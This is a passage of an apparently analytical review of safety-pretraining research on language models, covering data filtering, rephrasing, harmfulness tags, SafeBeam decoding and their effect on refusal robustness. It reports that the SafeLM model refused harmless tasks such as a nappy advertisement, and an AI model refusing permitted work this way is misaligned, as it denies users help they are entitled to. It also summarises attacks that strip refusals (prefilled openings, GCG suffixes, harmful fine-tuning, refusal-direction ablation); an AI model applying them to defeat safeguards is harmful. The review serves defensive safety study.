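Maini and colleagues summarise the base-model result as a fourfold drop in harmful continuations, from 44 per cent with standard pretraining to 11 per cent with safety pretraining. The 11 per cent figure requires tag-aware decoding. With ordinary decoding, the safety-pretrained model's rate was 28.8 per cent, so slightly less than half of the improvement came without tag-aware decoding.

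*Safety Pretraining* also describes the fine-tuning result inaccurately, as a near-quadrupling of compliance with harmful requests for the ordinary model and a marginal increase for the safety-pretrained ones. In its own chart, compliance rises from 1.6 to 38.8 per cent for the ordinary model, a factor of about 24, and from 0.7 to 23.0 per cent for the safety-pretrained model. Safety pretraining reduced the increase from about 37 percentage points to about 22. That is a real benefit, but the safety-pretrained model still complied with nearly a quarter of harmful requests after fine-tuning on arithmetic, so its safety training did not remain intact.

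In each row, the model's final rate is a little below its rate as a base model. Instruction tuning brought all three models close to zero, and one pass of training on mathematics problems reversed most of that drop. The comparison is rough because the base models continued texts while the later ones answered requests, but it suggests that the final column mostly reflects dispositions the models acquired in pretraining, which reappear once the effects of instruction tuning fade.

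The GSM8K test measures how durable safety behaviour is under one kind of change to the weights, but it doesn't show where that behaviour sits in the representations. If a model's refusals depended entirely on one direction, and training on arithmetic happened to leave that direction alone, the model would do very well on the test but lose every refusal when someone removed the direction. A model whose refusals rest on several independent features could do badly if the fine-tuning weakened all of them a little. Agnihotri and colleagues used ablation on these models to find out whether the behaviour is concentrated or spread.

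Average scores on nine standard tests of general ability barely changed. Maini and colleagues report 42.8 per cent for the model trained on raw data and 42.9 per cent for the one trained with rephrased text, refusal dialogues and moral education. But some of those tests could hardly have detected a loss. All the models scored 27 to 29 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, and 19 to 21 per cent on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20.

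### The released model under other tests

The group published a base model and an assistant under the name SafeLM. The file name on the model card for locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct* includes rephrasing, refusals and moral education but not tags, so this assistant seems to correspond to the fifth row of the first table.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, a different team (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeLM with an ordinary baseline and with their own method, which inserts short safety judgements throughout the pretraining text. SafeLM refused nearly all direct harmful requests, but it did poorly when an attacker supplied the first words of a compliant answer. When the researchers fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, the success rate of attacks on it rose above 75 per cent. Safety pretraining may therefore slow the accidental loss of safety but offer little protection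 against someone trying to remove it.

These rates are not comparable with those of Maini and colleagues, partly because the judge that Li, Tang and colleagues used counts vague answers, very short answers and any expression of willingness to help as successful attacks. The models were also trained differently. The two teams' baselines have the same architecture, but the newer one was trained only on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. On Maini and colleagues' base-model test, the newer baseline had an attack success rate of 9.9 per cent, against 44.1 per cent for the earlier one. That gap is larger than the effect of most of the interventions.

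### Refusing harmless requests

A model can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too much. Maini and colleagues checked for this with 300 requests from PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful or controversial. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into helpful, unhelpful, partly refused and fully refused, and the safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the ordinary one. The paper's introduction, however, mentions modest harm to helpfulness from over-refusal, which is hard to reconcile with this result. On everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset, Sam and colleagues found slightly better compliance when the interventions began early in pretraining, but with tag-aware decoding, early interventions led to slightly more refusals.

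Li, Tang and colleagues judged the released model much less favourably, describing it as severely prone to over-refusal. SafeLM refused to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan, partly on the ground that the style was not culturally appropriate. It also refused to draft an advertisement for nappies, on the ground that it would not help promote products, especially children's products.

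The evidence for this verdict is mixed. On 300 Alpaca prompts, SafeLM was helpful 88.7 per cent of the time and the baseline 93.7 per cent, a difference of about 15 prompts. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as those about format, SafeLM scored 13.1 per cent and the baseline 27.4 per cent under strict marking. But when a judge compared each model's Alpaca answers with those of an older OpenAI model, SafeLM won 38 per cent of the time and the baseline 23 per cent. A model that refused many harmless requests would be unlikely to do better than the baseline on that comparison.

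The two teams also asked different questions. Maini and colleagues gave both of their models the same instruction tuning, so their comparison isolates the effect of the pretraining text, at least on the 300 prompts they used. The baseline of Li, Tang and colleagues had a different instruction-tuning dataset and a sixth as much pretraining text, so its lead on IFEval could come from either difference. Both findings can be correct if the shared instruction tuning makes all the Safety Pretraining models refuse too readily, whatever text they were pretrained on. Over-refusal would then be a poor argument against safety pretraining, but it would still complicate the study of these models' representations, because if a model also refuses some of the harmless prompts, part of the refusal signal cancels out of the difference-in-means direction.

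## Filtering and rephrasing: how much the model sees of harm, and in what setting

Filtering reduces the amount of pretraining text about harmful subjects, while rephrasing keeps the subjects but changes the text around them. Either could change how the model represents harm, and so how easily someone can later edit its behaviour. Most of the evidence concerns filtering, and it appears to conflict. In one set of experiments, models trained on almost no toxic text were harder to stop from producing it. In another, models trained on almost no text about a dangerous technical subject still lacked knowledge of it after thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

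### Why rare concepts share their directions

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average prediction error over all the text. A concept's effect on that average depends on how often the concept appears and how badly the model predicts the text when it does. If hate speech appears in one passage in ten, errors on it add 100,000 times as much to the average as equally large errors would if it appeared in one passage in a million. At the lower frequency, training does almost nothing to keep the concept's direction separate from others, so a rare concept tends to overlap with common ones.

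Li and colleagues tested this in a network small enough to measure every feature. They generated training sequences from three cyclic Markov chains, random processes that step through the same four symbols by different rules. Three chains and four symbols gave 12 features, which a small transformer had to fit into a residual stream of four dimensions. They varied how much less data one chain supplied than the other two. For each mixture, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and estimated the feature directions with linear probes. They then computed each feature's entanglement, defined as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature.

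No arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions can keep every entanglement below about 0.43. Entanglement in the trained networks was much higher, averaging about 0.8 for features from the two chains with plenty of data. Features from the chain with scarce data started out more entangled and fell to roughly the same level as their data increased. This suggests that more data reduces the extra entanglement caused by scarcity, but it doesn't show that more data gives a concept its own direction.

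Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found related evidence in full-sized language models. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, they studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they fitted a single linear map from the model's representation of the subject ("France") to its representation of the answer ("Paris"). They then used the map to edit the subject's representation and counted how often the model switched to the intended new answer. The edits worked better for relations whose subjects and answers had appeared together more often in the training text (correlation 0.82). They worked almost perfectly once the average pair had appeared together in that text about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. Whether a model reached that count early or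 late in pretraining made no difference.

Stars and their constellations were an exception to the usual link between recalling a fact and representing it linearly. The average pair appeared together only about 21 times in the training data, yet OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time when the prompt included a few examples. The linear edit worked only 44 per cent of the time. A model can evidently learn something from rare text without storing it in a form that a simple edit can change. If safety behaviour worked the same way, scarce training text might make it harder both to remove and to strengthen.

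That is speculation, since the study is correlational and covers only facts whose answer is a name. Its thresholds also do not provide a rule for filtering, because a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens probably mentions violence far more than 4,000 times even after a filter has removed the worst material.

### Adding 4chan to the pretraining text

To test the idea on toxicity, Li and colleagues pretrained versions of OLMo 1B on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ran from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 fixed, so the total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models per mixture, with different random seeds.

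The researchers first compared a model trained without 4chan data and one trained with 25 per cent 4chan data. Each has 384 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier positions in the text. The researchers trained a probe on every head to classify statements about demographic groups as toxic or harmless. Average accuracy was higher in the 4chan model (p = 0.0002), but only by about one percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). Heads from the same training run are not independent observations, so the small p-value is weak evidence that another pair of runs would differ in the same way. The 4chan model also had more heads with very high accuracy, which may be the more useful finding because the researchers' steering method acts only on the best heads.

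Li and colleagues conclude that toxicity has a less entangled representation in models trained on more toxic text, but in OLMo they measured how well probes separate toxic from harmless text, not entanglement. The steering experiments give more direct evidence about entanglement, since steering along a less entangled direction should allow a stronger effect with less damage.

The steering method, inference-time intervention, shifts activations in 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model generates text. An automatic scorer then rated the toxicity of the model's continuations of two sets of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured prediction loss on ordinary web text, because this loss rises as steering damages the model.

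| Steering | Toxigen: clean / 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean / 10% 4chan | Loss: clean / 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering reversed this with almost no increase in loss, as the hypothesis predicts. The results for stronger steering fit the hypothesis less well. At the strongest setting, loss rose by 0.61 in the 4chan model and by 0.28 in the clean one, so steering along the 4chan model's supposedly cleaner direction did more damage, though it also removed more toxicity. Comparing the models at similar loss is fairer, with medium steering for the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering for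 the clean model (2.88). The 4chan model is then still much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8), but it has no advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

The benefit extended beyond steering to DPO, a form of preference training, after which the clean model scored 38.9 on Toxigen and the model with 10 per cent 4chan data scored 27.5. The gap was much smaller after supervised fine-tuning, at 39.3 against 37.6. With strong steering, adversarial prompts succeeded slightly less often against the 4chan model (38.5 per cent) than against the clean model (46 per cent).

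Toxicity under steering rose again when the proportion of toxic text went above 10 per cent, although it stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues found the best proportion by trial and do not expect it to carry over to other models. General ability hardly changed across the mixtures. In models trained on equal numbers of tokens, MMLU scores ranged from 31.2 to 32.8 per cent, though guessing alone would give 25 per cent.

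These results may not apply to refusal. Toxicity is a quality of what a model writes, while refusal is a response to what someone asks, so a model could represent one cleanly and the other badly. 4chan also differs from C4 in more than toxicity. Its posts are short, informal, often political and written as replies, and any of those features might have helped. Adding the same amount of polite forum conversation would have been a useful control. The models were also small and were trained on about 4 per cent as much text as the Safety Pretraining models.

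Open-weight models pose a further difficulty because steering helps only if whoever runs the model keeps it on, and without steering, the model trained on 4chan is worse. Li and colleagues also never tested refusal, so their experiments don't show whether exposure to harmful text makes a refusal direction easier to remove.

### Filtering out a whole subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, took the opposite approach and tried to keep a model from learning a subject at all. They chose biology related to biological weapons and tested for it with questions about harmless proxy knowledge. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8 per cent of the main corpus. The stronger filter discarded all flagged documents. The weaker one did the same for most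 of training, but in a short final phase it passed flagged documents to a classifier, which let nearly half of them back in. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the training computation.

A model can score 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, the standard test of this knowledge, by always choosing the longest of the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. On these, the unfiltered model scored about 44 per cent and the model with the weaker filter 34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models kept their general knowledge, and the one with the weaker filter scored 44.7 per cent on MMLU, against 45.7 per cent for the unfiltered model.

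The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, harmless training also undid most of the effect of safety instruction tuning in the model with ordinary pretraining.

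If someone removed the refusal direction from a filtered model, the model might respond to a dangerous question, but it would not have learned the information needed to answer it. Whether safety is concentrated or spread out matters little here, because no internal feature has to suppress that information.

O'Brien and colleagues did not run that ablation, and their models had no chat training to teach them to refuse. In their closest experiment, they perturbed the models' activations directly to draw out correct answers. This failed when the models rated each answer separately but worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because it made the models better at guessing. They leave it to future work to find out what ignorance looks like inside a network.

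Related work suggests that filtering works beyond this one case. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data of protein language models made them worse specifically at tasks involving viruses, and that the effect grew with model size. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with interleaved pretraining updates that make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. They tested this on medical knowledge. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to match an unfiltered model's performance on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone.

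The most serious weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and put a paper abstract containing the answer in each prompt, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that collecting suitable text would be the harder part for an attacker, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make.

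How well filtering works also seems to depend on what it removes. O'Brien and colleagues retested two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, an ordinary one and one trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was substantially easier to break with prompts that contained examples of compliance. As an explanation, they propose that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents, so a filter can catch most of them, whereas a model can pick up a tendency to comply with requests from almost any text in which people answer questions.

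This explanation removes much of the apparent conflict between the two lines of research. Li and colleagues studied a tendency, which a small amount of bad text can help developers control, while O'Brien and colleagues studied knowledge, which a model cannot use if it never acquired it. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the retest supporting it used one pair of small models.

### How developers make rephrased text

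Maini and colleagues rewrote many objectionable documents to keep the history and science in them. They used Llama 3.1 8B to turn documents with safety scores of 1 to 3 into SafeWeb, a synthetic corpus of more than 100 billion tokens. For each document, the pipeline randomly picked one of several formats, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a script for a teacher, a conversation between a parent and child, or a video for children.

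Under the shared instructions, the rewriter must keep all the central ideas, explain why a sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. Most of the formats address middle-school children. Maini and colleagues developed these instructions by trial and error. An early prompt for a high-level summary produced text that skipped important details, while a prompt for a script that a teacher could read aloud preserved more of the facts.

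Their published example starts from a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The page consists of a short caption and boilerplate about signing in to comment. In the rewritten version, a child asks about an old postcard, and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history connected to racism. The rewrite keeps the subject and adds an explanation and a moral judgement. But the published opening of the conversation leaves out Duluth and 1920, and it describes the victims hanging from trees, which the caption does not mention.

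The moral education texts are further from their sources because they were converted twice. Maini and colleagues first turned the most harmful documents into refusal dialogues, then used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each dialogue as a third-person article with headings, like those on educational websites. They instructed the model to focus on the ethical principle rather than the particular request. The articles may retain little of the original documents, but they still associate a kind of harm with the reasons against it, without the fixed openings of an assistant's refusal.

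Rephrasing would probably affect a model's representations differently from filtering. Filtering makes a harmful subject rare, while rephrasing keeps it fairly common but surrounds it with warnings, reasons, and talk of victims and consequences. The model might therefore link the subject to many other features, and several of those features could support a refusal. Or the model might learn something much simpler. If nearly every sensitive subject is written about in the voice of a kind adult talking to a child, that voice could become a single feature, which would again concentrate safety behaviour. We cannot tell which of these happens from the training text alone.

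*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) also applied rewriting to much rougher material, 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board, the same kind of text that Li and colleagues used raw. The rewritten messages scored lower for toxicity than conversations a language model generated from scratch. Pretraining one model on the raw messages and another on the rewritten ones, with everything else equal, would be more informative than a toxicity score for the text, because it would show how the change of setting affects the representation of toxicity.

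O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing real biology with plausible nonsense, hoping that false beliefs would protect a model better than ignorance. Training on the false documents did not clearly improve on filtering, and the models' scores rose on several tests, which was the opposite of the intended effect. The researchers suspect that text merely sounding like biology made the models better at exploiting the questions.

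### Filtering and rewriting compared in an invented world

It is hard to know exactly what a model has or has not seen when it is trained on real text. Li, Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a small medical world, MedSafetyWorld, with 10,000 fictional compounds, such as glynervoxil, and 1,500 fictional outcomes, some safe and some unsafe. They decided which compounds, alone or in pairs, lead to which outcomes, and used a large set of templates to write these links as ordinary sentences.

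A statement can run forwards, from a compound to its outcome, or in reverse, from an outcome to a compound that causes it. Only reverse statements about unsafe outcomes count as harmful, because a reader could learn from them how to hurt someone. Forward statements about unsafe outcomes are allowed, since patients have good reason to ask about side effects.

The researchers pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens each, then taught them all to answer ordinary questions and refuse harmful ones. Every model refused direct harmful requests. The researchers then tried two separate attacks, supplying the first word or tag of an answer (prefilling) and fine-tuning the models on safe data. An attack succeeded if the model named a correct compound.

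| Pretraining text | ASR with prefilling | ASR after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6 per cent | 43.2 per cent |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0 per cent | 62.0 per cent |
| All statements about unsafe outcomes removed | near zero | near zero |

A fifth method, which adds regular safety judgements to the text, did much better than filtering or rewriting and belongs with harmfulness tags.

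The filtered model's training data contained no sentences that went from an unsafe outcome to its cause. The data did include statements that particular compounds cause particular harms, and the model had learned from safe examples how to go from an outcome to its cause. It could combine the two to identify the cause of an unsafe outcome, so removing every harmful statement was not enough to remove the harmful knowledge.

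Removing all mention of unsafe outcomes did remove it, but accuracy on benign questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent. Li, Tang and colleagues treat this as severe damage to the model's usefulness, but the test partly explains the size of the fall. It covers three kinds of benign question, and one of them asks about the unsafe effects of compounds, which the filter had deleted. If the three kinds are equally common and equally hard, a model that lost only the ability to answer questions about unsafe effects would score about 49 per cent. The drop may therefore reflect the intended loss of knowledge more than any wider damage. Losing information about side effects would still make a medical assistant less useful.

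The result agrees better with *Deep Ignorance* than it first appears to, because O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed nearly everything that touched on the subject, not just dangerous instructions. This resembles the broad deletion in MedSafetyWorld, the only deletion that worked there. A filter that removes explicit instructions but leaves the underlying facts may protect much less, particularly as models get better at combining facts.

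Rephrasing looks worse in MedSafetyWorld than in the Safety Pretraining models, where adding rephrased text lowered the attack success rate by about ten points compared with safe text alone. However, the two experiments rephrased different material. In MedSafetyWorld, each rephrased sentence described the outcome as dangerous but still linked it to the compound, so the training text contained the answer to the harmful question. SafeWeb used milder documents, and Maini and colleagues did not rephrase the most dangerous ones in this way. The measures also differ, since an attack in MedSafetyWorld succeeds only if the model has learned the correct compound, whereas Maini and colleagues' classifier labelled answers as harmful or not without checking them against known facts. Rephrasing could plausibly make a model more likely to refuse harmful requests without making it less able to answer them.

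MedSafetyWorld's models are less than a tenth the size of the Safety Pretraining models, and its sentences come from templates and cover only links between names. Its results therefore don't indicate how often attacks would succeed on a real assistant, but they do show that a model can learn to produce harmful answers from a corpus that contains none.

### What rephrasing does to representations

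There is little direct evidence on how rephrasing alone changes a model's internal representations. Maini and colleagues measured behaviour, as did Li, Tang and colleagues. The closest measurement is by Sam and colleagues, who trained linear probes on the activations of models with different pretraining schedules to separate safe from unsafe web text. Some of these models received rephrased text and refusal dialogues but no harmfulness tags. The probes separated the two kinds of text slightly better when the new text began earlier in pretraining. This improvement was clearest in the last layer and weaker in the first and middle layers.

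The schedules introduced rephrased text and refusal dialogues together, so the small gain could come from either. Starting earlier also increased the total amount of both. The probes classified web documents rather than requests.

One of the four base models was trained on only safe text throughout. If later starts reduce separability only slightly, unsafe text must still have been fairly easy to distinguish in that model's activations. But the model was the least safe of the four under ordinary decoding, so its weakness was probably not a failure to recognise harm. That fits Maini and colleagues' explanation that such a model has not learned how to respond.

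Agnihotri and colleagues used ablation to test whether rephrasing gives a model more than one internal basis for refusal, using a model whose pretraining data included rephrased text but no refusal dialogues.

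## Harmfulness tags: marking harmful text, and when to start

Filtering and rephrasing keep raw harmful text away from the model. Harmfulness tags leave that text in the training data and mark it, so the model learns to recognise harm while it learns to predict text. Tagging makes harmful text easier to distinguish from harmless text in the model's representations. It is much less clear whether tagging makes a model refuse harmful requests, or keeps it refusing after the model is edited.

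### How predicting a tag requires an estimate of harm

Maini and colleagues used a special token to mark potentially unsafe content. They inserted it at random positions in every passage their classifiers had flagged, and never in safe text. The inserted tokens made up at most 5 per cent of a passage's length. The training objective stayed the same, so the model was trained to predict the tag like any other token.

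Because the positions are random, the model cannot learn to expect the tag after a particular word or at the end of a sentence. It can predict the tag only by working out whether the passage is harmful. If *p* is the probability that the passage is harmful, given the text so far, the best possible prediction is

probability of the tag = 0.05 × p.

The model should give the tag a probability of 2 per cent in a passage that is 40 per cent likely to be harmful. It makes a prediction at every position of every document, so it needs a running estimate of how likely the text is to be harmful.

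Tagging harmful text should also give harm a clean direction in the model's activations. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with that token's weight vector. Training on tags pushes the final activations for harmful text further along the tag's vector and those for harmless text away from it. The tag's weights therefore act as a linear probe for harm, trained alongside the model on the whole corpus. Li and colleagues argued that scarce concepts end up sharing their directions with others. By the same reasoning, a distinction that affects every prediction should get its own direction.

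The tags themselves weaken this pressure, however. Once one tag has appeared, it marks the passage as harmful, and the model can predict further tags without using the content. At a tag rate of 5 per cent, the first tag appears after about 20 tokens on average. A lack of tags is also evidence that a passage is harmless, since only about one harmful passage in 20 would reach 60 tokens without one. The model therefore has to detect harm from the words themselves mainly near the start of a passage.

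Maini and colleagues compared tagging rates of 3, 5 and 10 per cent, with their other interventions in place. The attack success rate was lowest at 5 per cent, but they do not report by how much. They explain the result as a balance between keeping the tags sparse and giving the model a strong enough signal. The 10 per cent rate may also have done worse than 5 per cent because it reveals the label sooner, after about 10 tokens on average, and interrupts the text more often.

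### Recognising harm without declining

Unlike a refusal, which replaces harmful text, a tag only labels it. In the tagged training data, the harmful passage continues after each tag, and the model learns to predict the rest of it. Nothing in this training makes the harmful continuation less likely, so a model could estimate harm perfectly and still write the next harmful sentence.

In finished chat models, recognising harm contributes to refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions can make a model refuse them. But part of this link depends on the chat template, which models normally learn in post-training. When the researchers left out the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, refusals of the same harmful requests fell from 96 to 59 per cent in Llama 3 and from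 98 to 81 per cent in Qwen2. Tags might therefore improve a model's recognition of harm, but something else has to turn that recognition into a refusal.

### Earlier labels came before the text

The first experiments with pretraining labels put each label before the text it described. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They placed a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence, chosen by an automatic score, and began generation from the "good" token. This lowered the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, where 1 would mean certainly toxic. Filtering also worked well, but it reduced general ability more than tagging did on two of the three tasks they studied.

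Korbak and colleagues also tried introducing feedback only after ordinary pretraining on 50 or 90 per cent of the data. Neither version matched the models that had labels throughout. But the models that started late also saw far fewer labelled sentences, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, a problem that recurs in later work.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tested two kinds of label on models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. MEDA puts a toxicity score before a text, and INST puts a plain sentence there, such as "This is a non-toxic post." When the prompt began with a non-toxic instruction, INST cut the probability of a toxic continuation by 61 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for filtering. Without that instruction, the improvement was 54 percentage points smaller.

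A model trained on text with a label at the start mainly learns to write text that fits the label, so a user can steer it by supplying the label they want. If tags are instead scattered through the text, the model learns to classify whether the text it has already processed is harmful. Using that classification requires a different way of generating answers.

### Tag-aware decoding

Maini and colleagues' method, SafeBeam, modifies beam search, a standard procedure that develops several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones. At each step, SafeBeam works as follows:

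1. It extends every partial answer with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended answer, it looks one token ahead and computes the probability that the tag would come next.
3. It drops the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps the most probable texts and repeats the process.

Suppose four candidates have harmfulness-tag probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 2 and 4 per cent. SafeBeam drops the last two, even if they are the most likely continuations. If the probabilities were 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5 per cent, it would still keep the first two, although all four are probably harmful. SafeBeam compares candidates with one another instead of applying a fixed threshold, so it can produce a refusal only if one of the candidates is a refusal.

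The relative comparison may also help. During training, a long stretch without tags was a sign of safe text, so the probability of a tag might fall as an untagged answer gets longer. If it fell equally for all candidates, SafeBeam would still drop the same half.

The method makes generation slower, because the model has to process every candidate before the algorithm discards half of them. Like steering, it works only while whoever runs the model keeps it on. After mathematics fine-tuning, the safety-pretrained model's attack success rate was about 8 per cent with the method and roughly 20 per cent without it.

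### Tags in pretraining or only in fine-tuning

Adding tags during instruction tuning would take far fewer resources than adding them to a pretraining corpus, so Maini and colleagues compared a model with tags in pretraining to one with tags only in instruction tuning. After both models had the same mathematics fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 8 per cent for the model with tags in pretraining and about 30 per cent for the other. They conclude that tags added in fine-tuning have only a superficial effect.

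The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of early tags. The 8 per cent figure matches the model whose pretraining data also included rephrased text, refusal dialogues and moral education, while the other model had ordinary pretraining. Those interventions lowered the rate from 38.8 to roughly 20 per cent without SafeBeam, so they could account for much of the 22-point gap. A comparison that isolated the effect of timing would need two models pretrained on the same text, with tags in only one model's pretraining data.

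### A verdict after each passage

Li, Tang and colleagues point out another drawback of random placement. A tag can land before the harmful content it is supposed to mark, for example in the harmless opening sentence of a violent story. Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, inserts a verdict at regular intervals, and each verdict applies to the text immediately before it.

They split every document at sentence boundaries into passages of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labelled each passage "safe" or "unsafe", and they inserted the label after the passage, adding a category of harm if it was unsafe. They also added the token that ends a document after each unsafe label, so the model learns to stop writing once it has labelled a passage unsafe. The instruction-tuning data used the same format, with one label for the user's request and others throughout the answer.

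The main models have 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Before post-training, the attack success rate was 9.9 per cent for the ordinary base model and 2.9 per cent for the one trained with verdicts. After instruction tuning, the researchers tested two attacks. One supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. The other used an algorithm called GCG to search for a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the model comply. The table gives the share of answers that a judge rated as complying.

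| Attack | Ordinary pretraining | SafeLM | Verdicts in pretraining and post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening | 64.2 per cent | 60.9 per cent | 7.5 per cent |
| GCG on DirectHarm4 requests | 21.2 per cent | 24.9 per cent | 2.9 per cent |
| GCG on AdvBench requests | 35.7 per cent | 23.6 per cent | 1.6 per cent |

The verdicts also helped in MedSafetyWorld, an invented medical world, where supplied openings succeeded 7.6 per cent of the time, compared with 30.6 per cent with filtering alone.

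Most of the improvement comes from post-training. Adding verdicts only in post-training reduced the success rate of supplied openings from 64.2 to 17.7 per cent, and adding them in pretraining as well reduced it to 7.5 per cent. Adding them only in pretraining did not help (65.5 per cent), and the GCG attack on AdvBench then succeeded 60.2 per cent of the time, compared with 35.7 per cent against the ordinary model. Verdicts in pretraining therefore improved resistance to attacks only when post-training also taught the model to write verdicts in its answers.

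The comparison with SafeLM gives little evidence on whether verdicts work better than tags, because the released assistant seems to have had no tags in its pretraining data. When Li, Tang and colleagues ran it with SafeBeam after fine-tuning on harmful answers, the attack success rate still exceeded 60 per cent, but SafeBeam may have had no trained tag to use. The two models also had different post-training, which can greatly affect the results. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, gave SafeLM's base model their own instruction tuning. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 33.2 to 17.3 per cent, but attacks on it succeeded more often.

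Li, Tang and colleagues also tested fine-tuning attacks, assuming that the developer controls both the fine-tuning and how the model runs. The developer could mix about 30 of its own training examples into the user's data and make every answer begin with a verdict. With both measures, 7 per cent of attacks succeeded after fine-tuning on harmful answers, compared with 79.5 per cent without them. Even fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the success rate from zero to about 21 per cent. Neither measure would be available for an open-weight model.

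The researchers did not probe the models' activations or remove any directions, so their experiments reveal little about where the new behaviour sits. The closest evidence is how well the models classify text. With verdicts in both pretraining and post-training, the model flagged 91.2 per cent of unsafe responses, up from 80.4 per cent with verdicts in post-training alone, but it also raised slightly more false alarms. Adding verdicts to pretraining improved classification at every model size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, though the advantage over using them only in post-training shrank quickly as size increased. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that larger models might need verdicts only in a later part of pretraining.

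A model with verdicts can avoid a harmful answer by refusing at the start or by stopping after an unsafe verdict. Ablation could test whether these two behaviours rely on the same features. If they rely on different ones, the model might still stop after losing its refusal direction, but if both depend on the same harm feature, one edit could disable both.

### Starting after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining

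Sam and colleagues asked when such interventions should begin. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe text only and switching to the full set of interventions after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the tokens. A fourth model trained on safe text throughout. They ran the experiment once with rephrased text, refusal dialogues and tags, and once without the tags. They tested each model as a base model, after instruction tuning, and after fine-tuning on school mathematics. They also tested the models against the GCG attack.

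The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers.

| Test | Safest start with ordinary decoding | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 or 60 per cent | 0 per cent |
| After instruction tuning | 20 or 60 per cent | 0 per cent |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20 per cent | 0 per cent |
| GCG attack | Little difference | 20 or 60 per cent |

Starting the interventions early did not reduce general ability. The model with interventions from the start averaged 37.2 per cent on seven standard tests, compared with 36.1 per cent for the model trained only on safe text. The gap was larger on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the models scored 12.7 and 6.0 per cent respectively, possibly because the safe-only corpus leaves out some facts.

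To see how the schedules affected the models' representations, Sam and colleagues trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web documents. They trained each probe on 500 examples of each kind, using the activation at a document's last token in the first, 13th or last of the 24 layers. Starting earlier improved separability slightly without tags and much more with them, and the model with tags from the start had the highest AUC. The trend was similar across the three layers and appeared in both the base and instruction-tuned models. Separability was greatest in the last layer.

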